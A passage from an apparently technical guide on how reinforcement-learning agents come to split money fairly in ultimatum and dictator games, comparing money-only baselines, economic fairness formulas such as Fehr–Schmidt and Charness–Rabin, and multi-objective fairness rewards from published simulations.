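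The two results are compatible because a different player gives in after a refusal in each. In the calculation for Zheng and colleagues' agents, the proposer gives in, so a longer future makes refusing more profitable for the responder. In Mandal and colleagues' result, the responder gives in, and a longer future gives the stingy proposer more rounds to make up for the one it lost. Mandal and colleagues also found that a copying proposer paired with a responder that never accepts less than half resists stingy pairs at any discount factor. That responder behaves much like the successful ones in Zheng and colleagues' fair pairs.

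Fairness is high in short games partly because of the set-up. Three of the four strategies in each role open with half, so nine of the sixteen possible pairings begin with an even deal, and in a short game the first round makes up most of the result. Even so, a tester shouldn't assume that raising the discount factor makes a money-only baseline fairer.

### Even offers without a future

Agents rewarded only with money can reach an equal split even if they ignore later rounds. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used a simpler rule than Q-learning. Each option has a number called a propensity, and an agent picks an option with a probability equal to that option's share of the total propensity. After each round, the agent adds the money it earned to the propensity of the option it used. The rule has no discount factor and no state, so an agent can't refuse an offer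 in order to earn more later. The agents also learn only from what they could observe in a real game, so they don't see the other player's threshold.

In this version of the ultimatum game, proposers can offer from 1 to 9 out of 10, and responders choose the smallest offer they will accept. Each player's propensities start with a total of 10. If the nine options share this equally, each has a propensity of 1.11 and an 11% chance of being chosen. A proposer that offers 5 and gets a deal adds 5 to that option's propensity, which raises its chance to 41%. A responder that accepts an offer of 1 adds only 1 to the option it used, which raises its chance to 19%. Because proposers learn faster from moderate deals than responders learn from small ones, proposers often stop making very low offers before responders have learned to accept them.

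Roth and Erev ran 100 pairs with random starting propensities for 100,000 rounds. In the version that permanently removes options with less than a 1% chance of being chosen, the proposers' most common offer was as follows.

| Most common offer out of 10 | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 6 or more | 18 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 4 | 23 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 5 |

Only five pairs reached the textbook offer of 1, but only 18 settled on half, and in 64 the proposer usually kept more than half. Pairs ended up much closer to the textbook offer in a different version, in which agents try neighbouring options and all propensities shrink by 0.1% after every round. The most common offer was 2 in 80 of that version's 100 pairs, and all five pairs that the researchers ran for a million rounds moved on to 1. Forgetting past rounds led to less fair play here, as a high learning rate did in Zheng and colleagues'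 simulations, although the mechanisms differ.

Roth and Erev applied the same rule to a market game in which rival buyers bid for one object, and the agents were bidding almost the entire value within 100 rounds. Slow learning in general therefore does not explain the moderate offers in the ultimatum game. Running a market game like this alongside the ultimatum game is a simple way to check that a learning rule can reach an extreme outcome when the incentives favor one.

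### Does this explain why people are fair?

Zheng and colleagues argue from their simulations that maximising accumulated reward is enough to explain how fairness emerges. Their explanation doesn't require outside factors such as reputation, or the assumption in most earlier models that agents copy successful neighbours. They also note that their responders usually reject offers below 20% of the sum, as people do.

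However, people make even offers even when there is no accumulated reward to maximise. Roth and Erev used data from an experiment in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States in which each participant played ten rounds in the same role, each against a new opponent, so a responder who refused 300 tokens out of 1,000 could not get a better offer from the same proposer later. Yet the most common first-round proposal in all four countries was an equal split. Zheng and colleagues' agents settled on the unfair deal when future rewards counted for little (a discount factor of 0.1). The agents also needed tens of thousands of rounds to settle, whereas the people made their first proposals without having played any. People in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, also often give something.

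The claim could still hold if people learn to be fair in repeated dealings with family and colleagues and carry the habit into the laboratory. The simulations don't test this, because they don't include an agent that learns in repeated play and then meets a stranger once. Roth and Erev's work has a similar gap. When they took the starting propensities from the first two rounds of the human data, their agents followed the later changes well. The most common offer fell from 5 to 4 after about four rounds in the Israeli simulations and stayed at 5 for a thousand rounds in the Slovenian ones, in line with what the participants did in their ten rounds. But the learning rule can't explain the even offers of the first round, because they were an input to these simulations.

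So the simulations support a narrower conclusion, that money and repeated play are enough to make some artificial agents split equally. Zheng and colleagues write that behavioural experiments would have to confirm that reinforcement learning explains human behaviour. A later survey, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), reports that a low learning rate and a high discount factor also produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where there is no sum to divide. This suggests that the two settings help agents coordinate in repeated games generally, whether or not people would call the outcome fair.

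### When the partner is the one who dislikes unequal offers

*Cognitive Models as Simulators* describes agents that "learn about fairness" by playing against a simulated human responder. The responder accepts offers that seem better than it expected. A negative emotional state increases the weight it gives to losses and a positive state reduces it, so its mood affects which offers it refuses.

The proposer chooses among eleven offers, from 0% to 100% of the sum, and counts how often the responder has accepted and refused each one. Before every round, it uses those counts to draw a plausible acceptance rate for each offer, multiplies that rate by the utility of the money it would keep, and makes the offer with the highest result. This method, called Thompson sampling, tries uncertain offers often at first and rarely later. The reward is the utility of the proposer's own share if the responder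 accepts, and the responder's share does not count toward it. The article describes the utility function as the responder's, but the formula applies it to what the proposer keeps.

After 10,000 rounds with a responder in a neutral mood, the proposers settled on offering 50%. After 100,000 rounds, they settled on 60% with a responder in a negative mood and 40% with one in a positive mood. The researchers trained the proposers separately for each mood, and the algorithm receives no information about mood. Only the simulated responder is averse to inequality. Each proposer learned which offer earned the most from its responder, although the researchers describe this as adapting to the responder's emotions.

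The offer of 60% is the most informative of the three, because an agent that valued equal division would have no reason to offer more than half. If utility is proportional to money, offering 60% beats offering 50% only when the responder accepts even splits less than 80% as often as it accepts offers of 60%. People accept an even split almost every time, so the responder in a bad mood was unusually likely to reject one.

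Real acceptance rates can also push a money-only proposer toward either a low offer or an equal split. In the experiments that CORE Econ presents, 58% of American students accepted an offer of 10%, but only 2% of Kenyan farmers did, and everyone in both groups accepted half. If the players are dividing 10 dollars, an equal split earns the proposer 5 dollars from either group, while offering 1 dollar earns an average of 5.22 dollars from the students but only 18 cents from the farmers.

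### What a tester can learn from an even offer

An even offer is evidence of concern for fairness only to the extent that money-only agents trained the same way don't make it. Suppose a tester gives 20 pairs of agents a second reward for fairness, as in experiments described later, and 19 pairs split equally. If 80% of money-only pairs also split equally, 19 or more out of 20 would do so about 7% of the time without any fairness reward. In a dictator game, where fully trained money-only agents give nothing, a few even splits would be much stronger evidence.

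The tester knows what an even offer costs the proposer when its partner is scripted, but not when the partner is another learning agent. A lower offer might earn the proposer 2 dollars more in the next round, or it might lead to a run of refusals that costs more than the lower offer gains. The tester can find out by freezing the responder after training and playing every possible offer against it.

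An agent may make an even offer because it expects lower offers to be refused, because the pair settled on even offers by chance early in training and never moved away from them, or because its reward includes the partner's payoff. Separating these causes requires the control tests in a later section. For the comparison to be useful there, the baseline has to match the agents under test in everything except the reward, including the learning rate, the discount factor, the menu of offers, the number of rounds and what each agent can observe. The tester should also report how many pairs ended in each outcome, because an average offer of 0.4 can mean that every pair offers 0.4 or that half offer 0.3 and half offer 0.5.

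## Writing fairness into the reward

To make an agent value fairness, a designer has to decide how much to reduce its reward for an unfair split. Keeping all 10 dollars then earns a reward of less than 10, and the size and shape of the deduction determine whether the agent gives away half, a little or nothing. Most of the available formulas come from economists, who wrote them to explain why people make fair offers and refuse unfair ones.

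### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, start from a player's own payoff and subtract one penalty for being behind the other player and another for being ahead:

value = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's. The term max(y − x, 0) is how many dollars the player is behind, or zero if it isn't behind. With more than two players, the formula averages the gaps between the player and each of the others.

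Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. They also keep β between 0 and 1, because a player with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce its lead by a dollar. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind and has an α of 4 would give up a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

Now suppose a dictator gives away g dollars out of 10, where g is at most 5. It keeps 10 − g and is ahead by 10 − 2g, so the split is worth

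10 − g − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each dollar given away changes the value by 2β − 1. If β is below 0.5, giving lowers the value, so the dictator gives nothing. If β is above 0.5, every dollar up to the fifth raises the value, so the dictator gives half. It never gives more than half, because it would then both lose money and fall behind. The cutoff matches the 50 cents a dictator pays to remove each dollar of inequality.

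| Dictator–recipient split | Value if β = 0.4 | Value if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 8–2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 5–5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The 8–2 split is never the best option, whatever β is.

The responder's choice depends on α instead. Take a sum of 1 and an offer of s, which is less than half. If the responder accepts, it gets s and is behind by 1 − 2s. Rejecting is worth 0, so it accepts when

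s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, or s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

When α is 1, the acceptance threshold is one third, so in a $10 game with whole-dollar offers the responder rejects $3 and accepts $4. The threshold is a quarter when α is 0.5 and four ninths when α is 4, and it stays below half for any α.

Because α governs rejections and β governs gifts, a designer can build an agent that refuses 3 dollars as a responder but gives nothing as a dictator, for example by setting α to 1 and β to 0.4. A tester who saw only its rejections might wrongly expect it to be generous.

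The best offer for a proposer who cares only about money depends on the responders' α. To fit the results of ultimatum experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. Against such responders, the proposer earns the most by offering one third of the pot, which 90% of them accept, for an average of 0.60 of the pot. An offer of four ninths is always accepted but earns only 0.56, and an offer of a quarter earns an average of 0.45.

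### Gifts between nothing and half

Human dictators often give something less than half. In the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, by Fehr and Schmidt's count, about 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their formula can't produce these intermediate gifts and suggest a penalty that rises more steeply as the lead grows. A simple version squares the difference:

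value = x − k(x − y)²

A dictator's split is then worth 10 − g − k(10 − 2g)². Giving one more dollar costs the agent a dollar and reduces the penalty at a rate of 4k(10 − 2g), so the agent stops giving when its lead has shrunk to 1/(4k). With k = 0.05, the lead is 5 dollars and the gift is 2.50. This split is worth 6.25, compared with 5 for keeping everything and 5 for an equal split. If the agent can offer only whole dollars, gifts of 2 and 3 are both worth 6.20, and two agents with different random seeds may settle on different ones.

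Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the squared penalty is sensitive to the stakes. The agent above always keeps 5 dollars more than the other player, so it gives nothing out of 5 dollars, 7.50 out of 20 and 47.50 out of 100. As a responder, it would refuse an offer of the entire 100 dollars, because its reward for accepting would be 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −400. A designer who wants to vary the stakes can divide the squared difference by the sum of the two payoffs. With k = 0.5, the agent then gives a quarter of any amount.

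In *ERC*, Ockenfels and Bolton (2000) model a player who, for any given payoff, is best off when its share of the total equals the average share. They leave the exact function open, so a designer has to choose one. The squared penalty is a valid choice in a 10-dollar game, because the difference in dollars between the players is always 20 times the distance between the player's share and one half. An agent with this penalty never gives exactly half as a dictator, because closing the last few cents of the gap barely reduces the penalty but still costs money.

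The two models make different predictions for an unusual ultimatum game that Fehr and Schmidt (2006) discuss in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, a survey of this literature. A rejection in this game leaves both players with 10% of what they would have received. If the proposer offers 2 dollars out of 10, rejecting leaves the responder with 20 cents and the proposer with 80, so the responder's share is 20% either way. A responder that cares about its share and its own money therefore accepts. A Fehr–Schmidt responder with an α of 1 rejects, because accepting is worth 2 − 6 = −4 and rejecting is worth 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40.

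In larger groups, a player that compares itself only with the average can't tell whom to punish. If everyone but one free rider contributes to a common fund, the contributors end up below the average. A contributor would then improve its relative position just as much by punishing another contributor as by punishing the free rider.

### Rewarding kindness and punishing unkindness

An agent with any of these rewards treats an offer of 2 dollars the same way whether the proposer or a random device chose it, but people respond differently in the two cases. In an experiment by Sally Blount that Fehr and Schmidt describe, some responders rejected unequal offers even from a random device, but acceptance thresholds were significantly higher when the proposer had chosen the offer.

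Matthew Rabin's 1993 model includes intentions. It measures a player's kindness by taking the payoff she gives the other player, subtracting the midpoint between the most and the least she could have given, and dividing by that range. (The midpoint ignores outcomes that are worse for both players.) The value of an outcome is then

value = x + (other player's kindness) × (1 + own kindness)

Suppose a responder gets an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 and believes that the proposer expected her to accept anything. He could have given her between 0 and 10 dollars, so his kindness is (2 − 5)/10 = −0.3. Accepting has a kindness of 0 and rejecting has a kindness of −1. Accepting is worth 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 and rejecting is worth 0, so she accepts. But if the sum is 1 dollar and he offers 20 cents, his kindness is still −0.3. Accepting is worth 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so she rejects. Fehr and Schmidt criticise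 the model for this because kindness has no unit, so adding it to money makes the player's choices depend on the currency.

Rabin's model is also hard to program, because the reward depends on what the agent believes its partner expects, and a simple Q-learning agent has no such beliefs. The model can't produce generous dictators, because the recipient has no choice to make. Its kindness is therefore zero, and only the dictator's own payoff counts. A 2004 model by Mathias Erlei, which Fehr and Schmidt also describe, is more practical. It puts less weight on the other player's payoff if that player has violated a fairness norm, which a program can check from the offer and the alternatives. However, Erlei found that this term made little difference in the games he studied.

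### Raising the lowest payoff

A maximin rule, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, judges an outcome by how much the worst-off person gets. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin combined it with the total payoff in a 2002 model:

value = (1 − c)x + c[d · min(x, y) + (1 − d)(x + y)]

The number c is the weight on social goals, and d divides that weight between the lowest payoff and the total. In a 10-dollar dictator game the total is always 10, so only the agent's own payoff and the lowest payoff depend on how much it gives. The agent gives half if c(1 + d) is greater than 1 and nothing if it is less. As a responder it accepts any positive offer, because a rejection reduces its own payoff, the lowest payoff and the total.

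Including the total payoff in the reward matters when giving creates money. *Direct Tests* describes a dictator game in which both players start with 10 dollars and every dollar the dictator gives adds 3 dollars to the other player's payoff, so giving all 10 produces a 0–40 split. A Fehr–Schmidt dictator gives nothing at any α or β, because giving would lose it money and leave it with less than the other player. In the Charness–Rabin model, each dollar given changes the dictator's utility by 3c(1 − d) − 1, so the dictator gives if c(1 − d) is above one third.

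People seem to differ in which of these goals they pursue. Fehr and Schmidt report on dictator games run by James Andreoni and John Miller in which the cost of giving varied. About 30% of participants equalised the payoffs, 20% maximised a weighted total and almost half kept nearly everything.

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, turn maximin into a bonus. Their agents gather berries in a gridworld and can throw some to each other. After each action, the program estimates from health and berries how long each agent can survive. In their algorithm, the acting agent gains 0.4 points if the lowest estimate rises and loses 0.4 if it falls. (Their description of the simulations differs slightly, with the penalty applying when the agent could have raised the lowest estimate but chose not to.)

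The bonus is the same for a small improvement as for a large one, which would encourage token gifts in a dictator game. If a dictator that starts with all 10 dollars earned a bonus of 1.50 for raising the lowest payoff, it would give 1 dollar, since a larger gift costs more and earns no extra bonus. With a bonus of 0.40, it would give nothing. Making the bonus proportional to the improvement avoids token gifts, but the dictator would again give either nothing or half.

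### Setting a minimum offer

A designer can also impose a hard limit, such as "never offer less than 40%", by removing the buttons for 0 to 3 dollars. In the test with four situations described earlier, a money-only agent would then offer 4 dollars to the lenient partner, the strict partner, the dictator's recipient and the empty seat. This suits a designer who needs a guaranteed minimum, but the offers don't measure how the agent trades money against fairness, because it has to offer 40% however much money it loses by doing so and won't give up any money to offer more.

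If a fixed penalty replaces the limit, the agent can break the rule when enough money is at stake. A dictator with 10 dollars gains 4 dollars by giving nothing instead of 40%, so a penalty of 5 stops it. With 100 dollars it gains 40, and the same penalty is too small.

The table compares the rewards, assuming that the agent can divide dollars exactly and has learned the best choice.

| Reward | Gift as dictator, out of 10 dollars | Smallest offer accepted |
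|---|---|---|
| Money only | 0 | Any positive offer |
| Fehr–Schmidt, α = 1, β = 0.4 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Fehr–Schmidt, α = 1, β = 0.6 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Squared penalty, k = 0.05 | 2.50 | 1.91 |
| Rabin | 0 | Depends on beliefs and currency |
| Maximin, c = 0.6, d = 1 | 5 | Any positive offer |
| Money only, offers of at least 40% | 4 | Any positive offer |

### One reward or separate objectives

So far the designer has combined money and fairness before the agent learns anything. A multi-objective agent keeps its Q-values for money and fairness apart and combines them only when it chooses an action, a step called scalarisation. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

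combined value = (1 − w) × money value + w × fairness value

The fairness weight is w. Suppose the agent is the dictator and the fairness value is minus the difference between the two payoffs.

| Gift | Money value | Fairness value | Combined, w = 0.2 | Combined, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8 | −6 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The agent switches from giving nothing to giving half at a weight of one third, equivalent to a β of 0.5. It never gives an amount in between because each of the five dollars loses it one point of money and gains it two points of fairness, so if the first dollar is worth giving, all five are.

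The weight at which the agent switches to giving half also depends on how the designer measures fairness. If fairness is the lower of the two payoffs, each dollar given adds only one point of fairness, and the agent switches at a weight of 0.5. An agent with a weight of 0.4 would therefore give nothing under this measure but half under the previous one. A report that an agent "puts 40% weight on fairness" can't be interpreted without the measure and its unit.

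To get intermediate gifts, the designer can use the squared difference as the fairness value or combine the goals in another way. For example, the reward can be the dictator's payoff raised to the power 1 − w, multiplied by the recipient's payoff raised to the power w. This reward is highest when the gift is 10w dollars, so a weight of 0.3 leads to a gift of 3 dollars. In repeated games, the designer must then decide whether to combine the goals in each round or over the whole game. If a dictator gives everything in one round and nothing in the next, the product is zero in both rounds. But each player averages 5 dollars, so the product calculated from the averages is as high as for two equal splits.

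If the weight is fixed and the game lasts one round, an agent that learns from a single weighted sum of money and fairness makes the same choice as one that learns the two rewards separately and then combines them with that weight. The single reward is simpler. Separate rewards are better when the tester wants to try many weights without retraining, and they also help explain failures. If an agent gives nothing, the tester can check whether it has learned that an equal split is fair but money outweighs fairness in the sum, or whether it never learned that an equal split is fair.

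In longer games, changing the weight without retraining is less reliable, because Q-values include future rewards, which depend on the agent's later actions and therefore on the weight. Updates to both sets of Q-values must also use the same next action, the one with the highest combined value. If each set used its own maximum, the money values would be based on the agent keeping everything next round and the fairness values on it splitting equally.

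A designer can also use separate objectives to derive a single reward. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, presents an algorithm that adds an ethical reward to an agent's environment and guarantees that the agent earns the most reward by behaving ethically. In the example above, any weight over one third would achieve this if "ethical" means an equal split. The guarantee depends on the designer's definition of ethical behaviour, and an agent that trains too briefly may still not find the best policy.

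### Games with many time steps

In a gridworld, two agents may earn their rewards at different moments. Suppose they take turns picking apples, one apple per step. If we apply the Fehr–Schmidt formula to their rewards at each step, the gap is always one apple. The gap would be the same if one agent picked every apple.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, solve this by comparing running totals in which older rewards count for less. At each step t, the program updates every agent's total e from its latest reward r:

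e(t) = γλ · e(t − 1) + r(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is another number that the designer sets. The agent's reward at each step is what it has just earned, minus α times the amount by which its total is behind the others' on average, minus β times the amount by which it is ahead. (In the published equation, both totals in the last term have the other agent's label, apparently a misprint.) Each agent can also observe everyone's totals, so it has the information to predict the penalty.

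If γλ is 0.9, the gap between two agents that take turns settles at about 0.53 apples. If one agent picks an apple at every step and the other gets none, the gap rises to 10. Smoothing therefore clearly separates the two cases, although it still penalises turn-taking a little.

It also changes what α and β mean. With γλ at 0.9, an apple adds 1 to an agent's total now, 0.9 at the next step, 0.81 after that, and 10 in all. For an agent that stays ahead of a single partner, a β of 0.05 therefore subtracts half an apple's worth of reward for each apple it picks, if we ignore the discounting of later penalties. Hughes and colleagues found their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. A β that low would have no effect on a dictator in a one-round game, so a designer can't copy values from one kind of game to the other.

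The totals record only what each agent received, so an agent that gets ahead because its partner was unlucky receives the same penalty as one that took its partner's apples. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that relying on outcomes instead of predictions is a known problem in highly random environments.

### What the formulas leave out

Except in the models that account for intentions, all of these rewards depend only on who receives how much. Fehr and Schmidt chose equal payoffs as their reference point because participants in an experiment enter as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. Outside such experiments, an equal split may not be fair.

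The Fehr–Schmidt reward ignores desert, for example. If one player did 70% of the work to earn the 10 dollars, many people would think she deserves 7, but an agent with this reward treats a 7–3 split the same as if nobody had worked. The designer can adjust for this by specifying what each player deserves and comparing x − 7 with y − 3 instead of x with y. A dictator who did 70% of the work and has a β above 0.5 will then keep 7 dollars, although the agent hasn't learned what anyone deserves.

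A reward that measures only money also leaves out need. Three dollars may matter far more to a hungry partner than to a rich one. Woodgate and colleagues bring some of this into the reward by comparing how long agents can survive, but they keep the maximin rule unchanged.

Entitlement depends on what people already have or have been promised. Fehr and Schmidt give the example of a landlord who raises the rent. People often consider this unfair to an existing tenant but not to a new one, even if both end up paying the same amount. A reward that compares only final payoffs can't distinguish the two cases.

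The final split also doesn't show whether the proposer was honest. A proposer who has 10 dollars, claims to have only 6 and offers 3 produces the same 7–3 split as one who openly offers 3 out of 10. Adding honesty as a third objective, as Haas suggests, would require a game in which the proposer can make such claims, and a record of whether they were true.

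## What agents learn when fairness is rewarded

Haas proposed an agent that trades money against fairness in the ultimatum game. Six years later, Zhang, Ou and colleagues trained agents close to her design (*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, 2026). Each agent keeps separate value estimates for the two goals and combines them using a fairness weight. This let the researchers raise the weight in small steps and observe how offers and acceptance thresholds changed.

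### Two Q-tables and a bonus

The game is the same as in the money-only simulations by Zheng and colleagues, except that the agents never swap roles. The three offers and thresholds are still 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the agents still remember the last round and act at random 1% of the time. The learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

Every agent has two Q-tables. It updates the money table using its own payoff and the fairness table using a bonus, r, which both players receive when their payoffs are equal and neither receives otherwise. The agent combines the tables with the weighted sum from the previous section, where w is the fairness weight.

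When the fairness weight was zero, so that agents were rewarded only with money, proposers and responders chose the fair option, 0.5, about 85% of the time and the low option otherwise. (One passage gives the money-only weight as 1, but by the paper's definition it is 0.) As the weight or the bonus increased, proposers came to offer half in nearly every round. The fairness reward could raise the share of even offers by only about 15 percentage points, because money and repeated play had already produced the rest.

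### How large the bonus has to be

Suppose there is one round and the responder accepts anything. Offering 0.3 is worth 0.7(1 − w) to the proposer, and offering half is worth 0.5(1 − w) + wr. Half is better when

wr > 0.2(1 − w)

With a bonus of 0.2, the two offers are equally good at a weight of 0.5, and the proposer should offer half at any higher weight. With a bonus of 0.5, this threshold drops to about 0.29.

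Dividing both sides by 1 − w gives the money value of the bonus, wr/(1 − w). The proposer should offer half when this exceeds 0.2, the money it gives up by splitting evenly. A weight of 0.5 with a bonus of 0.2 and a weight of 0.2 with a bonus of 0.8 are the same reward in different units, because both make an equal outcome worth 0.2. Zhang and colleagues expected the bonus and the weight to have qualitatively the same effect, and found this in their simulations. The money value of the bonus is therefore the right basis for comparing two such agents.

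The simulated proposers switched sooner than the one-round calculation predicts. After a round in which they had offered half and the responder would have accepted 0.3, they tended to cut their offer only at weights below about 0.3. One possible reason is that a low offer risks refusals in later rounds. Another is how the two tables learn, discussed below.

### Why responders accept less at middle weights

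At low weights, most responders insisted on half. As the weight increased, the most common threshold fell to 0.3, then returned to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues call the middle group "forgiving" and attribute the reversal to competition between the two goals. The table illustrates this competition with one-round values for a bonus of 0.2. A "stray" offer is an offer of 0.3 that a proposer makes at random.

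| Fairness weight | Money value of the bonus | Accepting a stray offer | Refusing it | More common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

At a fairness weight of 0.2, a responder gets more reward from accepting an occasional offer below half than from refusing it. Responders still mostly insist on half because this protects their income. A proposer with so little weight on fairness will cut its offer once the responder would accept less.

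At a weight of 0.5, proposers offer half regardless of the threshold, so a strict threshold no longer protects anything. The threshold matters only when the proposer randomly offers 0.3, in about one round in 300. The responder then gains more from 0.3 in money than from the bonus, which favors the lower threshold. This advantage is so small and rare that it isn't surprising that both thresholds survive.

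At a weight of 0.8, refusing the stray offer is worth more than accepting it. Refusing becomes the better choice when the money value of the bonus exceeds the 0.3 on offer. With a bonus of 0.2, this happens above a weight of 0.6. The other runs fit this explanation too. With the weight fixed at 0.2, the bonus would have to exceed 1.2 for strict thresholds to return, and Zhang and colleagues did not see them return within the range of bonuses they tried.

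The "forgiving" responders hardly ever see an unfair offer, so their apparent tolerance of unfairness probably wouldn't carry over to another partner. To find out how they would respond to unfair offers, a tester should freeze them after training and repeatedly make them low offers.

### A bonus for getting nothing

At a weight of 0.8, the responder has a reason to refuse because refusing earns the bonus r. If it turns down an offer of 0.3, both players get nothing, so their payoffs are equal and each receives r. Under this reward, a failed deal counts as just as fair as an even split.

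At a weight close to 1, proposers always offered half, and responders chose all three thresholds about equally often, including 0.8, which an offer of half cannot meet. If each threshold comes up a third of the time, a third of the rounds end with no money for anyone and the average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.33, while the fairness score stays perfect. Zhang and colleagues point out that zero payoffs satisfy their criterion.

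There is a case for rewarding refusals. A person who turns down 2 dollars out of 10 seems to prefer 0–0 to 8–2, and an agent that could never find a refusal worthwhile for its own sake would be a poor model of her. But she presumably likes 5–5 better than 0–0, and any fairness value that depends only on the gap between the payoffs, not just a fixed bonus, gives 0–0 the same top score as 5–5.

A designer could give the bonus only for accepted offers, or use the lower of the two payoffs as the fairness value. The lower payoff is 0 after a refusal, 0.3 after an accepted low offer and 0.5 after an even split. Under either rule, the responder gains nothing in that round by refusing a stray low offer. If the explanation above is right, strict thresholds should stop returning at high weights. Rerunning the simulations with one of these rules would test this, and the researchers have made their code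 available.

The bonus is also all or nothing, so an offer of 0.45 would earn no more of it than an offer of 0.3. This does no harm when there are only three possible offers, but an agent choosing among more closely spaced offers would get no credit for getting closer to half.

### Which future each table assumes

As the previous section explained, the updates to both sets of Q-values have to use the same next action, the one with the highest combined value. Zhang and colleagues' published rule instead updates each set using the next action with the highest value in that set.

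This makes no difference if the discount factor is zero. It also makes no difference if the responder accepts every offer, because the next round then looks the same whatever was offered.

It can matter when the current offer changes the partner's behaviour. Take a responder that accepts anything after an offer of half, but after an offer of 0.3 accepts nothing less than half in the next round. The bonus is 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.9. A proposer interested only in money would alternate, offering 0.3 when it can and 0.5 when it must. Facing the responder in its lenient state, it would have these Q-values:

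| Offer | Money table | Fairness table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 + 0.9 × 5.95 = 6.05 | 0 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 6.05 = 5.95 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.0 |

Offering half appears to cost the proposer only about 0.1 in money, because it keeps the responder lenient and lets the proposer take 0.7 in the next round. When the agent combines the tables, it offers half at any fairness weight above about 0.34. But in the next round the same comparison leads it to offer half again, so it never collects the 0.7 assumed in the estimated cost.

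If both of an agent's tables follow the actions it will actually take, the agent switches from alternating its offers to offering half every time at a fairness weight of 0.5. At a weight of 0.4, alternating is worth 4.01 by the agent's own scoring, and offering half every time is worth 3.80. The published rule would therefore produce a fairer proposer than its weight justifies.

It is unclear whether this happened in the simulations. The shift in the example, from 0.5 to 0.34, is similar to the difference between the one-round prediction and the switch that Zhang and colleagues observed at about 0.3. But their responders were also learning, and the threat of refusals could have had the same effect. To find out, someone could change one line of the program so that both tables use the next action with the highest combined value, then run it again. Until then, the weights at which behaviour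 changes are less reliable than the general finding that more weight on fairness leads to more even offers.

### A fairness reward for the responder only

In experiments with people, responders seem to care more about an uneven division than proposers do. Proposers also don't necessarily learn what the responder would have accepted. Zhang and colleagues built both differences into a second set of simulations. The proposer was rewarded only with money and remembered only its own last offer. The responder kept its two tables and full memory.

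When the responder's weight and bonus were low enough, nearly every pair settled on an offer and a threshold of 0.3. As the weight and bonus increased, nearly every pair moved to an offer and a threshold of 0.5. The proposers' reward was the same throughout. They offered half because their responders had learned to refuse anything lower, so an even offer from one of these proposers is evidence about the responder's reward.

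At the low end of this range, the responder is almost a money-only agent, so the result is relevant to every money-only baseline. Fair outcomes nearly disappeared, compared with about 85% when the proposer could remember the responder's threshold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that changing what the proposer observes completely suppressed fairness. This supports the earlier advice to rerun the money-only baseline whenever the agents can observe less.

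The proposer's reward and memory both changed between the two sets of simulations, so the results don't show how a fairness reward would affect a proposer with the shorter memory. Testing that would require another run in which proposers remember only their last offer but have both tables.

### Apples, waste and fines

Before these simulations, Hughes and colleagues, whose smoothed version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula appears in the previous section, trained neural-network agents with rewards for equality in 2018. Three of their games are small gridworlds with two agents in separate rooms. In one, which is close to a dictator game, all the apples start in the left room, and the left agent can press a button at any time to send every apple it hasn't eaten to the other room. In another, the left agent starts with twice as many apples as the right agent and can add some to the right room without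 losing any of its own. In the third, the right agent starts with half as many apples as the left and can destroy the left agent's remaining apples, also without losing any of its own.

Agents rewarded only for apples did not press the buttons, as a selfish player should. Agents with a penalty for being ahead pressed significantly more often in the two giving games, even though pressing in the first of these could only reduce their own apples. Agents with a penalty for being behind pressed the button that destroys the other agent's apples.

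Agents have to give something up for equality only in the first game, because they lose nothing by pressing the buttons in the other two. The number of presses also doesn't show how much an agent gives. With ten apples, an agent that presses after eating five splits them equally, but one that presses after eating nine gives away only one.

The main experiments used groups of five. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river, which earns the cleaner nothing directly. Groups with a penalty for being ahead solved the problem, with two of the five agents regularly clearing large amounts of waste. A penalty for being behind did not help. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so a group that picks too fast ruins its own supply. Here the penalty for being behind worked better, and only one agent needed to have it.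 Agents could fine each other, and this agent fined those that took too much. Each fine reduced the reward of the agent imposing it by 1 and the target's by 50. The group kept its apples but lost a huge amount of reward to fines.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. The damage from overpicking shows up long after the picking, when an agent has trouble connecting the two, but a penalty for inequality arrives sooner. Part of the improvement in these games therefore came from the timing of the penalties. When a fairness reward raises a group's income, the increase doesn't measure how much weight the agents put on fairness.

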